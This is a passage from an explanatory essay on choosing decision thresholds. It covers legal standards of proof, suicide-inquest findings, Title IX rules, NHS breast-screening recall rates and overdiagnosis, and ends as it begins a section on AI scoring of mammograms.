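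The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both positions. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. The two sides share that risk roughly equally in a dispute over money, while society takes on almost all of it in a criminal trial. A person facing indefinite confinement would lose much more from a mistake than the state would, so Burger held that the state had to prove its case by more than a preponderance of the evidence.

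He gave several reasons for not requiring the criminal standard. Doctors and relatives keep observing a patient, so they can often get a wrongful commitment corrected. A severely ill person whom a court wrongly releases is also worse off than a guilty person whom a jury wrongly acquits, because the illness itself limits the person's freedom. Under the expected-cost rule, both points support a lower threshold.

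Burger also argued that psychiatrists are rarely certain, so the state might never be able to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone is ill and dangerous. That uncertainty alone doesn't justify a lower threshold. If a wrongful commitment were nine times as bad as a wrongful release, and psychiatrists could never be more than 80% sure, the state should commit nobody. The argument also depends on the premise that leaving ill people untreated does serious harm, which Burger accepted.

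Burger admitted that nobody knew how much the wording of a standard affected verdicts, and suspected that people understood the middle standard least well. Kagehiro and Stanton's experiment, published six years later, gave some support to these doubts. He still thought the choice mattered, partly because the standard expresses how much society values a person's liberty.

Three years later, in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the middle standard to parental rights, holding by five votes to four that a state must have at least clear and convincing evidence before it ends them. The case began when New York officials took three children from John and Annie Santosky. New York allowed its courts to end parental rights permanently on a preponderance of the evidence, although it required clear and convincing evidence for a traffic offence. Thirty-five states required more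 than a preponderance to end parental rights.

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, compared the two errors. If a court wrongly leaves the parents' rights in place, the child usually stays in foster care, which he called an "uneasy status quo", whereas wrongly ending those rights permanently destroys a family. He also rejected a New York court's defense of the lower standard as a fair balance between parents and child, reasoning that until the state proves the parents unfit, the child shares their interest in avoiding a mistaken separation.

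He also thought mistakes were especially likely in these cases. The state has more money and expert help than the parents, and because it already has custody of the child, it can influence the events it later uses as evidence. It can also try again if it loses, as it had done with the Santoskys. If each attempt had a 10% chance of wrongly succeeding, there would be a 19% chance that at least one of two independent attempts wrongly succeeded.

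Blackmun insisted that courts set the standard in advance for a whole class of cases, because the parties and the judge need to know from the start how it divides the risk of error. He didn't think later review of individual cases could make up for a defective standard. Setting the standard in advance also prevents a judge from hearing the evidence first and then choosing whichever standard gives the result they want.

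New York argued that its other safeguards, including lawyers for the parents and several hearings, made the procedure fair. Blackmun answered that these measures give the judge better information but don't determine how sure the judge has to be. Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented, thought that careful procedures and strict definitions of neglect could make up for a lower standard. He was right that better procedures can prevent mistakes. But they don't make the two kinds of mistake equally bad, so they can't justify a threshold that treats them as equal.

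### Kaplow's criticism of the 50% threshold

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, complains that courts and textbooks barely justify the 50% threshold. The main argument he finds is that there is no obvious reason for any other threshold, and he suspects people favor 50% mostly because it is a natural focal point. Burger wrote in *Addington* that society has only a "minimal concern" with who wins a private dispute over money. Kaplow replies that, if so, it would be hard to see why civil courts exist.

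He also questions the idea that high stakes call for stronger proof. He uses the example of a criminal trial, but the point applies to civil cases too. High stakes make both errors worse, so they justify a higher threshold only if they make wrongly acting worse relative to wrongly doing nothing. This objection mostly doesn't apply to *Addington* and *Santosky*, because in both cases the Court compared the two errors as well as noting the high stakes.

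Kaplow then imagines doctors reasoning as courts do. They might recommend surgery whenever a disease was more than 50% likely, on the grounds that society has no special stake in the matter. Or they might say it is better to leave ten sick patients untreated than to operate on one healthy person. He calls such reasoning absurd and would have doctors weigh benefits against harms, as Pauker and Kassirer's rule does.

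A ratio between two errors can make sense, as in the 400-to-1 ratio for tuberculosis, which applies to only one disease. Courts apply the 50% threshold to everything from unpaid bills to medical negligence without comparing the two errors for each type of case.

Kaplow admits the analogy with medicine is imperfect, because many legal rules are meant to influence what people do before any case arises. Whether a patient has cancer doesn't depend on the doctor's threshold for treating it, but a factory owner who expects to be sued may take more care. Fear of mistaken verdicts can also discourage useful activity, for instance by making doctors avoid high-risk patients. Kaplow would set the threshold by weighing these two effects. He doesn't claim that 50% is too high or too low. His approach requires estimates that courts rarely have, such as how many patients doctors would turn away at each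 threshold, which may help explain why they have kept the simpler rule.

### One standard for hedges and children

Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, points out that courts use the same civil standard to decide whether a garden hedge is overgrown and whether the state should remove an at-risk child from their family. He finds this strange, since people usually want to be more certain when more depends on a decision.

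Kaplow's point about stakes weakens this complaint. A mistake about a hedge does little harm either way. Wrongly removing a child does terrible harm, but so does wrongly leaving one with a violent parent. If those two errors are equally bad, 50% is the right threshold here too. To justify a higher one, a critic has to show that wrongful removal is worse. In *Santosky*, the children were already in foster care, so wrongly preserving their parents' rights was unlikely to return them to danger. Wrongly leaving a child at home can be much worse. It would therefore be consistent to require stronger evidence for ending parental rights than for removing a child from home.

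Ross also considers whether standards should vary between individual cases, because two people accused of the same crime may pose different risks and face different punishments. Setting a separate standard for every trial has always been impractical, but he suggests that algorithmic tools might make it possible. Under *Santosky*, American courts could not set the standard of proof case by case, even with such tools.

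Ross is wary of flexible standards that depend only on consequences. If murderers were especially likely to reoffend, courts using such a standard might convict people of murder on weaker evidence than they required for petty theft. He would require more certainty where the punishment is harsher, but would not accept less in order to prevent reoffending. He reasons that by convicting someone, a court tells the community that it may blame and punish that person. That reasoning applies much less to child protection, where the main purpose is to keep the child safe.

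### When the only evidence is a statistic

Even if 50% is the right threshold, a probability above it may not be enough to justify a finding against someone. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known example in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. Nobody issued tickets, and no witness saw who climbed the fence. The organiser picks a spectator at random and sues for the price of admission. The chance that this person didn't pay is 50.1%, so on a literal reading of the civil standard the organiser should win.

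The organiser could then sue everyone else on the same evidence and win every time, making 499 people pay twice. This would produce slightly fewer errors than rejecting every claim, which would let off 501 people who owed money. Yet most people think the court should reject the claims. They tend to think so even if 900 of the 1,000 spectators got in without paying, so the problem isn't just that 50.1% is close to the 50% threshold.

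One reply is that the organiser's evidence is suspiciously thin. A claimant who could have kept ticket stubs or called witnesses, but didn't, may be hiding something, and courts have good reason to encourage better evidence. A version of this reply, made by the legal scholar David Kaye in 1979, explains many real cases, but it doesn't help when better evidence never existed.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a court needs individualised evidence, which has a suitable causal connection to what the defendant did. A guard who says she saw the defendant climb the fence may be mistaken, but if she is right, the climbing caused her to say so. The attendance figures have no such connection to this defendant. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher developed a related idea in 2012, emphasising incentives. If spectators will lose in court whether or not they paid, the threat of being sued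 gives them no reason to pay.

Other philosophers think the statistics are enough to hold a spectator liable, despite the intuition that they aren't. If 900 of the 1,000 spectators didn't pay, dismissing every claim produces 900 errors, while upholding every claim produces 100. They also point out that courts rely on DNA matches, which are statistical evidence too, so anyone who rejects the rodeo statistics has to explain what makes DNA different.

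A concept that Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, applies to legal standards helps to explain the difference. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the accusation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the accusation is false. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

At the rodeo, everyone was in the stands whether or not they had paid, so the defendant's presence there has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds stay at 501 to 499, and the case against the defendant rests only on the base rate. Now suppose a guard identifies the defendant as someone who climbed the fence. If she would say this of 80% of those who climbed it and 20% of those who paid, her evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability to about 80%. A good DNA match has a far higher ratio.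 A court could therefore accept DNA and reject the rodeo statistics by requiring evidence that distinguishes the defendant from the other people present.

The same distinction matters for classifiers. A calibrated score of 0.8 may reflect something unusual about a person's own conduct, or mostly their membership in a group where the label is true of 80% of people. The expected-cost rule treats both cases alike, but a person in the second case can make the same objection as a rodeo spectator. The objection is stronger when the system is used to accuse someone of wrongdoing than when it is used to offer them a medical test, since being offered a test doesn't imply that they did anything wrong.

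### Lowering the standard for suicide findings

In England and Wales, a coroner holds an inquest into any suspected suicide. Coroners once had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt before recording a suicide, even though an inquest doesn't put anyone on trial. This began to change after James Maughan died in Bullingdon prison in 2016. The coroner decided the jury could not safely reach a formal conclusion of suicide on the criminal standard, but asked it to describe the circumstances on the balance of probabilities. The jury said that he had probably intended to kill himself by hanging.

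Maughan's brother argued that the coroner should have applied the criminal standard to that statement too. The High Court ruled against him in July 2018, holding that the civil standard applied both to such statements and to formal conclusions of suicide. The UK Supreme Court, by a majority of three to two, confirmed that ruling in *R (on the application of Maughan) v Her Majesty’s Senior Coroner* (2020) and extended the civil standard to findings of unlawful killing.

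Lady Arden, who gave the leading judgment, thought that the criminal standard probably led coroners to record too few suicides. She also noted that attitudes to suicide had changed, and that inquests now aimed to investigate deaths and learn from them. A false positive does less harm if a finding of suicide carries less stigma, and a missed suicide does more harm if society uses the findings to prevent deaths.

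Lord Kerr's dissent was mainly about who could change the standard. The official form for recording inquests, set out in rules made in 2013, included a note that the criminal standard applied. He thought the note had made the standard a matter of legislation, so only Parliament could change it. The majority thought the note merely described the law as judges had developed it, so judges could still change it.

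The effect of the change is hard to measure. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported in December 2020 that the change had not significantly affected the recorded suicide rate, which had started to rise earlier. But coroners were classifying deaths differently. Among men in England whose deaths the ONS counted as suicides, the share with a finding of intentional self-harm rose from 78.7% in the second quarter of 2018 to 89.9% in the third quarter of 2020. For the rest, the coroner could not determine intent. Both groups are included in the official total, so moving a death from one to the other doesn't change it.

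With more years of data, the ONS changed its conclusion and now thinks the lower standard probably did increase the number of registered suicides, though not by enough to cause a clear break in the long-term figures, and that other factors contributed to the rise (ONS, 2025). Between 2017 and 2024, the rate of deaths from intentional self-harm rose from 7.7 to 10.1 per 100,000 people, while the rate of deaths with undetermined intent fell from 1.8 to 1.3. Even if that entire fall of 0.5 came from coroners reclassifying deaths as intentional self-harm, it would account for only about a fifth of the 2.4-point rise.

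If the rest of the rise had come from coroners recording suicides that they would once have called accidents, accidental deaths should have fallen. Instead, accidental hangings rose slightly and accidental poisonings rose by 47%, probably because more people were dying from drugs. Probable suicides also increased in 2018 and 2019 in Scotland, where the standard of proof had not changed. The timing is also unclear, because some coroners may have started applying the lower standard in late 2017.

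Swinand (2024), in *The Potential Impact of Changes in Burden of Proof to Determine Suicide*, compared England and Wales with Ireland and estimated that the change increased deaths attributed to suicide by about 8–20%. The estimate assumes that the two would otherwise have followed similar trends, and the rise in Scotland is a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

The ONS now marks the change with a vertical line on its main long-term charts and mentions it whenever it compares figures from before and after. Its *How suicide statistics are changing* (2025) credits the fact-checking organisation Full Fact with drawing attention to the risk that people would misunderstand the figures. Full Fact had found journalists and policy makers treating the rate of registered suicides as the actual suicide rate.

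### Campus sexual misconduct in the United States

American universities have to decide what to do when one student accuses another of sexual assault. Title IX, a 1972 law against sex discrimination in education, applies to universities that receive federal money, and the Department of Education has repeatedly changed the standard of proof they must use in these cases.

| Period | Federal position |
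|---|---|
| 2011–2017 | Preponderance of the evidence |
| 2017–2020 | Either preponderance or clear and convincing evidence |
| 2020–2024 | Either standard, but the same one for complaints against students and staff |
| August 2024 to January 2025 | Preponderance, unless the university used the higher standard in all comparable proceedings |
| Since January 2025 | The 2020 rule again |

The Department set out the 2011 position in a guidance letter, without the public consultation that a formal rule requires. Under President Trump, it withdrew the letter in 2017 and issued a formal rule in 2020. The Biden administration replaced that rule in 2024, but courts soon blocked the new one in 26 states. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Title IX Dear Colleague Letter*, a federal court in Kentucky struck down the 2024 rule nationwide on 9 January 2025. The Department rescinded it in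 September 2026. *Education Department takes 2024 Title IX rule off the books* (Modan, 2026) explains that this formalised what the courts had already done.

Both sides of this dispute can appeal to the reasoning in *Addington*. A university that wrongly rejects a complaint may leave a student sharing classes with the person who assaulted them, while one that wrongly upholds a complaint may expel an innocent student. If these harms are equally bad, the preponderance standard is right. But Burger noted that some courts require clear and convincing evidence in civil cases about fraud and similar wrongdoing, to protect defendants' reputations. A student wrongly found to have committed rape also suffers damage to their reputation, and may lose their education as well.

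The rules also differed in other ways that affect how often each error occurs. A December 2025 letter from DFI (2025), a conservative policy group, notes that the 2020 rule requires universities to presume that the accused is not responsible and to give both sides an equal opportunity to review the evidence. The National Women's Law Center's *Tennessee v. McMahon; Carroll Independent School District v. Department of Education* calls the 2020 rule harmful and says the 2024 version better protected student survivors.

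The 2024 rule let universities use a single investigator, which the 2020 rule had banned (Ballard Spahr, 2024). It also covered harassment that was severe or pervasive, while the 2020 rule had required it to be severe, pervasive and objectively offensive. That made complaints easier to prove even at universities that kept the same standard of proof, so a change in the number of findings after 2024 would not show the effect of the standard of proof.

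Under the current rule, each university must choose its standard of proof in advance and apply it to every formal complaint of sexual harassment. This meets part of Blackmun's requirement in *Santosky*, since students can know the standard before a hearing begins. But if the evidence makes an assault 65% likely, a university that uses the balance of probabilities will find the accused student responsible, while one that requires clear and convincing evidence will not.

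## Breast screening: how many women to call back

Breast screening programmes have to decide how suspicious an X-ray must look before they call a woman back for more tests. They usually leave that judgment to the specialists who read the images, so the threshold isn't written down as a score. But programmes count the threshold's effects much more carefully than courts count their mistakes. They know how many women they recall, how many of those women have cancer, and roughly how many of the women they cleared develop cancer before the next screen. The recall rate, the share of screened women they call back, is a rough measure of the threshold.

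### From mammogram to biopsy

The NHS in England invites women for a mammogram (a breast X-ray) every three years, from about the age of 50 until they turn 71. A mammographer takes two images of each breast, and two specialists read them. According to the NHS leaflet *Your guide to NHS breast screening*, 4 of every 100 women screened need further tests, and 1 of those 4 has cancer. The further tests may include a breast examination, more mammograms, an ultrasound scan or a biopsy (the removal of a small tissue sample).

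A false positive means an anxious wait, more tests and sometimes a needle biopsy. A few women have surgery that finds nothing dangerous. A false positive may also put women off their next screen, as van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) note in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*. A missed cancer has more time to grow, so it may need harsher treatment and is more likely to kill.

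Screening can also harm a woman through overdiagnosis, which means finding a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or shortened her life. The programme counts the cancer as a correct detection, but she may have surgery, radiotherapy or drugs she didn't need. Doctors can't tell which cancers would have stayed harmless, so neither they nor she will ever know whether the treatment was necessary. A simple count of false positives and misses therefore leaves out some of the harm that recalling more women can do.

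### Why American radiologists recall more women

*Comparison of Screening Mammography in the United States and United Kingdom* (Smith-Bindman et al., 2003) examined women aged 50 to 54 having their first mammogram. Recall rates were 14.4% and 12.5% in two American screening databases and 7.6% in the NHS. Yet radiologists found 5.8 and 5.9 cancers per 1,000 women in the American databases and 6.3 in the NHS.

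The gap between the United States and England persists. *Performance Benchmarks for Screening Mammography*, from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of American screening registries, draws partly on 458,175 screens with digital breast tomosynthesis, a form of 3D mammography. For England, the numbers of women recalled and cancers found come from NHS England's *Record breast screening level as NHS campaign urges millions more* (2025). The number of women screened, about 1.95 million, is calculated from the growth rate in NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026).

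| | United States, 3D mammography, 2011–2018 | England, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 8.3% | about 3.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 5.8 | about 8.6 |
| False positives per cancer found | about 13 | about 3 |

This comparison makes English screening look better than it is. English women wait three years between screens, while American women usually wait one or two, so more cancers have had time to appear by each English screen. Many American women also start at 40, when cancer is rarer. The 2003 comparison avoids most of this problem because it looked at first screens at similar ages, and the American recall rate was still nearly twice the English rate.

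Screening more often also gives each woman more chances of a false alarm. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 50% of American women who have 3D mammograms every year will have at least one false positive in ten years. Among those screened every two years, the figure is about 36%.

Part of the remaining gap probably comes from how much practice readers get. NHS readers must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, while American rules require only 960 over two years. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (Cornford, Cheung and colleagues, 2021) found that within the English programme, readers who examined more cases recalled fewer women but found just as many cancers. They had fewer false alarms because they were better at telling which women had cancer, not because they accepted more missed cancers.

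Double reading helps in a similar way, because when two NHS readers disagree, a third reader or a discussion can prevent an unnecessary recall. In the United States, a single radiologist usually decides. A large NHS trial is now testing whether AI could replace one of the two readers.

American radiologists also have reason to fear missing a cancer more than raising a false alarm, since a woman whose cancer they miss may sue. Elmore and colleagues surveyed American radiologists in 2005 and found that many thought fear of being sued raised their recall rates. But the radiologists who worried most, or who had faced claims, did not recall more women than the others. Elmore and colleagues suggested that nearly all American radiologists might be worried enough to raise recall rates nationwide. Comparing American radiologists with each other can't test that idea, because there is no unworried group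 among them.

Payment may have the same effect. Many American clinics earn a fee for each extra scan, whereas an NHS unit has a limited number of places in its assessment clinic. Blanks, Given-Wilson and colleagues, in *An analysis of 11.3 million screening tests*, observe that an English unit's recall rate rarely changes much once the unit has set that clinic's workload. They assume that the large differences between Dutch, British and American recall rates come mainly from how people value the two errors, and less from skill. The evidence on reading volumes suggests that skill matters more than they assume, so a country's recall rate isn't a direct measure of how its people value the two errors.

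### How many extra recalls it takes to find one more cancer

Blanks and colleagues used figures from all 80 English screening units for 2009 to 2016, plus some Dutch data, to model how many more cancers a higher recall rate would find. They separated the more dangerous cancers from low- and intermediate-grade ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. The dangerous group consists of invasive cancers and high-grade DCIS. For these cancers, the returns diminish quickly:

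| Screen | Increase in recall rate | Extra false positives per extra dangerous cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.6% to 7.0% | 90 |
| First | 7.0% to about 10.6% | 585 |
| Later | 2.6% to 4.0% | 45 |
| Later | 4.0% to about 6.1% | 317 |

This doesn't show in the average, because recalling 7% of women after their first screen produces only about nine false positives for each cancer of any kind.

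Detection of the milder forms of DCIS kept rising with the recall rate. On first screens, the units with the highest recall rates found 1.23 cases per 1,000 women, compared with 0.69 in the units with the lowest. These are the cases most likely to be overdiagnosed. Beyond a certain point, then, extra recalls mostly produce false alarms and diagnoses of doubtful value.

These estimates come from comparing units, which is a weakness. If less skilled readers recall more women without finding more cancers, the comparison will make extra recalls look less useful than they would be for a skilled reader who became more cautious.

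Burnside, Vulkan and colleagues (2018), in *Association between Screening Mammography Recall Rate and Interval Cancers*, looked at the other error by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due. They studied 5.1 million NHS screens from 2005 to 2008 and followed the women for three years. Recall rates ranged from 1.64% to 8.42%, and units that recalled more women had fewer interval cancers. On average, 80 to 84 extra recalls went with one fewer interval cancer. Blanks and colleagues break the study's result down into 180 extra recalls for first screens and 80 for later ones.

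This study also compared units, and it used older film mammograms. It found a significant relationship in every age group except women aged 55 to 59. Still, it is good evidence that a very low recall rate harms some women. An interval cancer usually has a worse prognosis than one found by screening, and the women affected had been told that their mammograms showed no sign of cancer.

The Dutch researchers Van der Waal and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing units by asking 21 radiologists to score each mammogram for suspicion, from −100 to 100, during their normal work in 2019. They later checked which women had developed cancer within two years. Because the scores ranked each radiologist's mammograms, the researchers could see what would have happened if the same radiologist had used a different cut-off.

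On average, a radiologist flagged 2.26% of the mammograms. Flagging one percentage point more would have found 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 screens, or about one for every 34 extra women flagged. Flagging one point less would have missed 0.65 more cancers per 1,000 screens, or about one for every 15 fewer women flagged. Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists were already flagging about the best share of mammograms, beyond which the number of cancers found begins to level off.

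But the shape of the curve can't show that 34 false alarms are too many for finding one more cancer. A woman who would accept 50 should want Dutch radiologists to flag more mammograms. Van der Waal and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the right range for recall rates is ultimately "a matter of policy".

The Netherlands has changed its policy. A 2005 simulation by Otten and colleagues suggested that the Dutch recall rate of about 1% was too low to catch some cancers that radiologists could find with little added harm, and they advised raising it to about 2%. *Delayed breast cancer diagnosis after repeated recall at biennial screening mammography* compares Dutch screens from before and after the change. The recall rate rose from 1.2% in 1997–2006 to 2.8% in 2007–2016, and the number of cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.6 per 1,000. That is about ten extra recalls for each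 extra cancer, far fewer than English units could expect. But digital mammography also arrived in those years, so the new threshold can't explain the whole increase in cancers found.

### Who sets the limits

For each measure, the NHS sets an "acceptable" level that units should always meet and an "achievable" level that they should aim for. The current levels in *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards* apply to data from April 2021 onwards.

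| | Acceptable | Achievable |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate, first screen | under 9% | under 7% |
| Recall rate, later screens | under 4% | under 3% |
| Positive predictive value, first screen | at least 8% | at least 12% |
| Positive predictive value, later screens | at least 24% | at least 33% |

A positive predictive value of 8% means 11.5 false positives for each cancer found, while 24% means about three. The NHS tolerates more false positives at the first screen because readers have no earlier images for comparison and cancer is less common in younger women.

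*Breast screening supporting information* explains how the NHS chose these numbers. The acceptable recall rate for later screens had been under 7%, and the programme cut it to under 4% after looking at the middle half of units' results from 2016 to 2019. Public Health England, which then ran the standards, also used PHE Screening's *Still time to have your say on revised NHS breast screening standards* (2020) to invite comments on the changes.

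This method makes the limits realistic, since many units already meet them, but it also carries forward those units' values. If most units were recalling too many women, or too few, we couldn't tell from a standard based on their past results. Blanks and colleagues estimate that with a 4% recall rate, later screens find 99% of the dangerous cancers that a higher rate could find, which is a better reason for the 4% limit than the one the NHS gives.

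The NHS standards set no minimum recall rate, although Burnside and colleagues argued that their results supported one. The NHS uses indirect checks instead. It warns that a very high positive predictive value may mean a unit is recalling only the obvious cancers. It also limits invasive interval cancers to fewer than 0.65 per 1,000 women in the first year after a screen, 1.40 in the second and 1.65 in the third. A limit on interval cancers makes more sense than a minimum recall rate, which a unit could meet by recalling more healthy women without finding more cancers. However, interval cancers take up to three years to appear, and a unit needs several years of data before its figures are reliable.

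Outsiders can check whether units comply. HSC Northern Ireland's *BSP Annual Report 2023 24* (2026) gives each unit's recall rate and colour-codes it by whether it meets the standard. On first screens the rates ranged from 3.7% in the Western area to 6.3% in the Eastern and Southern areas, all within the achievable limit. In England, inspectors visit units and publish their findings. NHS England's *Screening Quality Assurance visit report* on Nottingham, for example, covers a visit in May 2025.

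American controls are looser. The American College of Radiology has recommended a recall rate of 5% to 12%, but radiologists don't have to meet it. The ASCO Post's *Digital breast tomosynthesis may improve breast cancer screening performance in community settings* reports that 75.0% of radiologists using 3D mammography were within the acceptable range for recall, while 97.6% were within the range for cancer detection. Evidently, more radiologists find enough cancers than keep false alarms within limits. BCSC's *Performance Measures* charts the spread of individual radiologists' anonymized results around these ranges.

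The federal Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires every American mammography clinic to audit its results. The clinic must follow up positive mammograms, compare biopsy results with the radiologist's report, and review each radiologist's figures at least once a year. Since September 2024, it must also calculate recall rates, cancer detection rates and positive predictive values. The rules set no limits on these figures, so a radiologist can recall 20% of women without breaking the rules, but someone at the clinic will see the number.

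### Tracing the cancers that screening missed

A woman who gets a clear result and later develops cancer may go to a different hospital, so the screening unit won't necessarily hear about it. The NHS has to look for such cases by matching screening records with cancer records. It started screening in 1988, but *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme* (Bennett, Sellars and Moss, 2011) gave the first national rates based on individual records. For women screened between 1997 and 2003, it reported 0.55 interval cancers per 1,000 in the first year after a clear screen, 1.13 in the second and 1.22 in the third.

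NHS guidance called *Breast screening*, updated in November 2024, sets out what happens next. At least two reviewers independently examine the woman's old mammogram without seeing the images from her diagnosis. They note anything abnormal and how suspicious it looks, then compare the old images with the new ones to check whether it was in the same place as the cancer. They put each case into one of three main groups:

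| Finding | Approximate share of interval cancers |
|---|---|
| No sign of cancer on the old mammogram | 80% |
| Subtle signs that most readers would have missed | 13% |
| Clear signs that most readers would have spotted | 7% |

About 3 women in every 1,000 screened develop an interval cancer, and screening finds cancer in about 9. If every interval cancer counts as a miss, screening has a sensitivity of 75%. If only the 7% of interval cancers with clear signs count, it is about 98%. Both figures are correct, because the first measures how well three-yearly screening protects women and the second measures how well readers interpret the images. Changing the recall threshold mostly affects the 13% of interval cancers in between, along with some of the 7%.

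The reviewers also apply a threshold. They may classify a case as a clear error only if all of them agree that they would have recalled the woman. If they disagree, the case goes into the middle group. This protects readers from blame for difficult images, but it also reduces the number of recorded errors. Hindsight increases that number, because the reviewers know that every woman in the review went on to develop cancer. Mixing in mammograms of healthy women would reduce this bias, but the guidance doesn't list it as a requirement.

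When a review finds a clear error, the screening service must follow the duty of candour, a legal duty to tell patients about serious mistakes in their care. Other women with interval cancers can ask for the result of their review, and the NHS aims to provide it within four months of learning of the cancer. Reviewers also use the images to train mammogram readers.

### Lives saved and cancers overdiagnosed

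In 2012, an independent panel chaired by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot reviewed the evidence for the UK programme. It combined 11 randomised trials and estimated that inviting women to screening reduces deaths from breast cancer by 20%. It also estimated that screening prevents 43 deaths and causes 129 overdiagnosed cancers for every 10,000 women invited for 20 years from age 50, or three overdiagnosed cancers for each death prevented. Patient.info's *Breast screening with mammography* still cites the panel's figures for the reduction in deaths and for overdiagnosis.

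Across the country, that is about 1,300 lives saved and 4,000 women overdiagnosed each year, according to the NHS leaflet *71 or over you can still have breast screening if you choose*. The panel concluded that the programme does more good than harm and should continue, but a different panel could have accepted the same numbers and decided the opposite.

Critics disputed the panel's numbers from both sides. The surgeon Michael Baum argued in 2013 that the panel had left out deaths caused by treating overdiagnosed women, and that including them could cancel the benefit. Others pointed out that most of the trials began decades ago. Modern treatment saves many women whose cancers are found late, so finding a cancer early may now make less difference. On the other side, Euroscreen, a group of European screening researchers, estimated in 2012 that screening saves about twice as many women as it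 overdiagnoses.

These estimates differ so much because nobody can observe overdiagnosis directly. Researchers compare how many cancers doctors find in screened and unscreened women, then wait to see whether the difference disappears as slow-growing cancers cause symptoms in the unscreened group. If they stop too early, they will count cancers that screening merely found sooner as overdiagnosed. The panel relied on three trials that did not offer the comparison group screening at the end. These trials were the best evidence available, but they were old and limited.

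The NHS acknowledges in its published standards that there is no firm evidence that finding DCIS reduces deaths, and that some experts consider much of it overdiagnosis. Until better evidence arrives, it still tells screening units to find as much non-invasive cancer as possible, particularly high-grade disease. This is inductive risk of the kind Rudner described. The NHS had to choose a policy before the evidence was settled, and it openly decided that missing a dangerous case of DCIS would be worse than treating a harmless one.

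The NHS is less open with the women it invites. An earlier leaflet told them that screening overdiagnoses three women for each life it saves, which Understanding Uncertainty's *A visualisation of the information in NHS Breast Cancer Screening leaflet* showed in a diagram of 200 women. The current leaflet, rewritten in 2025, calls overdiagnosis the main risk of screening but doesn't say how common it is, though the leaflet for women over 71 does. NHS England published the new version during a drive to raise attendance, and *Tackling the uptake challenge* (2026) says that it reflects research into what stops women from attending. Uncertainty about the exact figure isn't a good reason to give women no number, because the leaflet could give a range.

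### What women say they would accept

Since women bear most of the harm from both errors, one could ask them how many false positives they would accept for each life saved. Schwartz and colleagues put this question to 479 women in *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results* (*BMJ*, 2000). They found that 63% thought 500 or more was reasonable, and more than a third would accept 10,000 or more. Women who had had a false positive themselves were just as tolerant.

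By that measure, the NHS is very cautious. In 2023–24, about 52,000 women in England had a false positive. If screening saves 1,300 lives a year, that is about 40 false positives for each life saved.

But it doesn't follow that the NHS should recall many more women. Schwartz and colleagues asked about the total number of false alarms for each life saved, while the decision to change a threshold depends on what the *extra* recalls achieve. Raising the recall rate on first screens above 7% produces 585 false positives for each extra dangerous cancer found, and finding a cancer earlier often doesn't change whether the woman survives. If it saved one woman in ten, there would be 5,850 false positives for each life saved. The women who would accept 10,000 would still accept this, but many of the others might not.

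Women's answers also depend on what they know. Only 8% of those surveyed thought that a mammogram could harm a woman without breast cancer, and 94% doubted that some breast cancers never progress. After learning about DCIS, 60% wanted to consider it when deciding whether to be screened. Women's tolerance of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that they would tolerate overdiagnosis, which most of those surveyed had never considered.

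In a 2015 survey, Van den Bruel and colleagues asked 1,000 people in Britain how much overdiagnosis they would accept from cancer screening. The average answer ranged from 113 to 313 overdiagnosed people per 1,000 screened, depending on the cancer and on how many deaths screening would prevent. Even the lowest average is roughly ten times the panel's estimate for breast screening. But people disagreed widely. Between 4% and 7% would accept no overdiagnosis at all, while 7% to 14% would accept it for everyone screened. The second group probably had not fully pictured a programme that gave every participant unnecessary cancer treatment.

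Surveys like these can show that a programme's threshold isn't far out of line with what the public wants. Doctors who overestimate how much patients dread false alarms can also learn from them. But surveys can't determine where to set the threshold, because the answers vary widely and respondents weigh imagined harms without paying for the extra clinics. A majority willing to accept those harms also can't consent for everyone else. A woman who thinks the risk of overdiagnosis is too high can refuse screening, but if she accepts it, the readers will judge her mammogram by the same threshold as everyone else's.

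## AI that reads mammograms: choosing and checking its threshold

An AI system gives each mammogram a score, so someone has to choose the threshold at which that score changes what happens next. The screening service then has to keep the threshold suitable as its machines and software change, which has proved harder than choosing it.

### What the score decides

Researchers have tried or simulated four main uses of the score, and an error costs something different in each.

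| Use | What a high score leads to | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Two radiologists read the mammogram instead of one | About a minute of reading | Only one radiologist looks for the cancer |
| Second reader | A vote to recall, which people review if the first reader disagrees | An extra review, perhaps a needless recall | The first reader has to spot the cancer alone |
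| Safety net | An alert about a mammogram that a radiologist has cleared | A second look, perhaps a needless recall | The same result as without AI |
| Ruling out | A radiologist reads the mammogram, while nobody reads the low-scoring ones | An ordinary reading | Nobody looks for the cancer |

The threshold can be low when AI is used for triage, because a false positive does little harm, but a safety net needs a high threshold, or mammogram readers will waste time on false alerts and learn to dismiss them all. A claim that an AI system catches 90% of cancers is therefore of little use without knowing what happens to the women it flags.

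### MASAI: a second reader for women who score 10

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish randomised trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with Transpara, an AI system that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. As *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the system marked suspicious areas on the high-scoring images.

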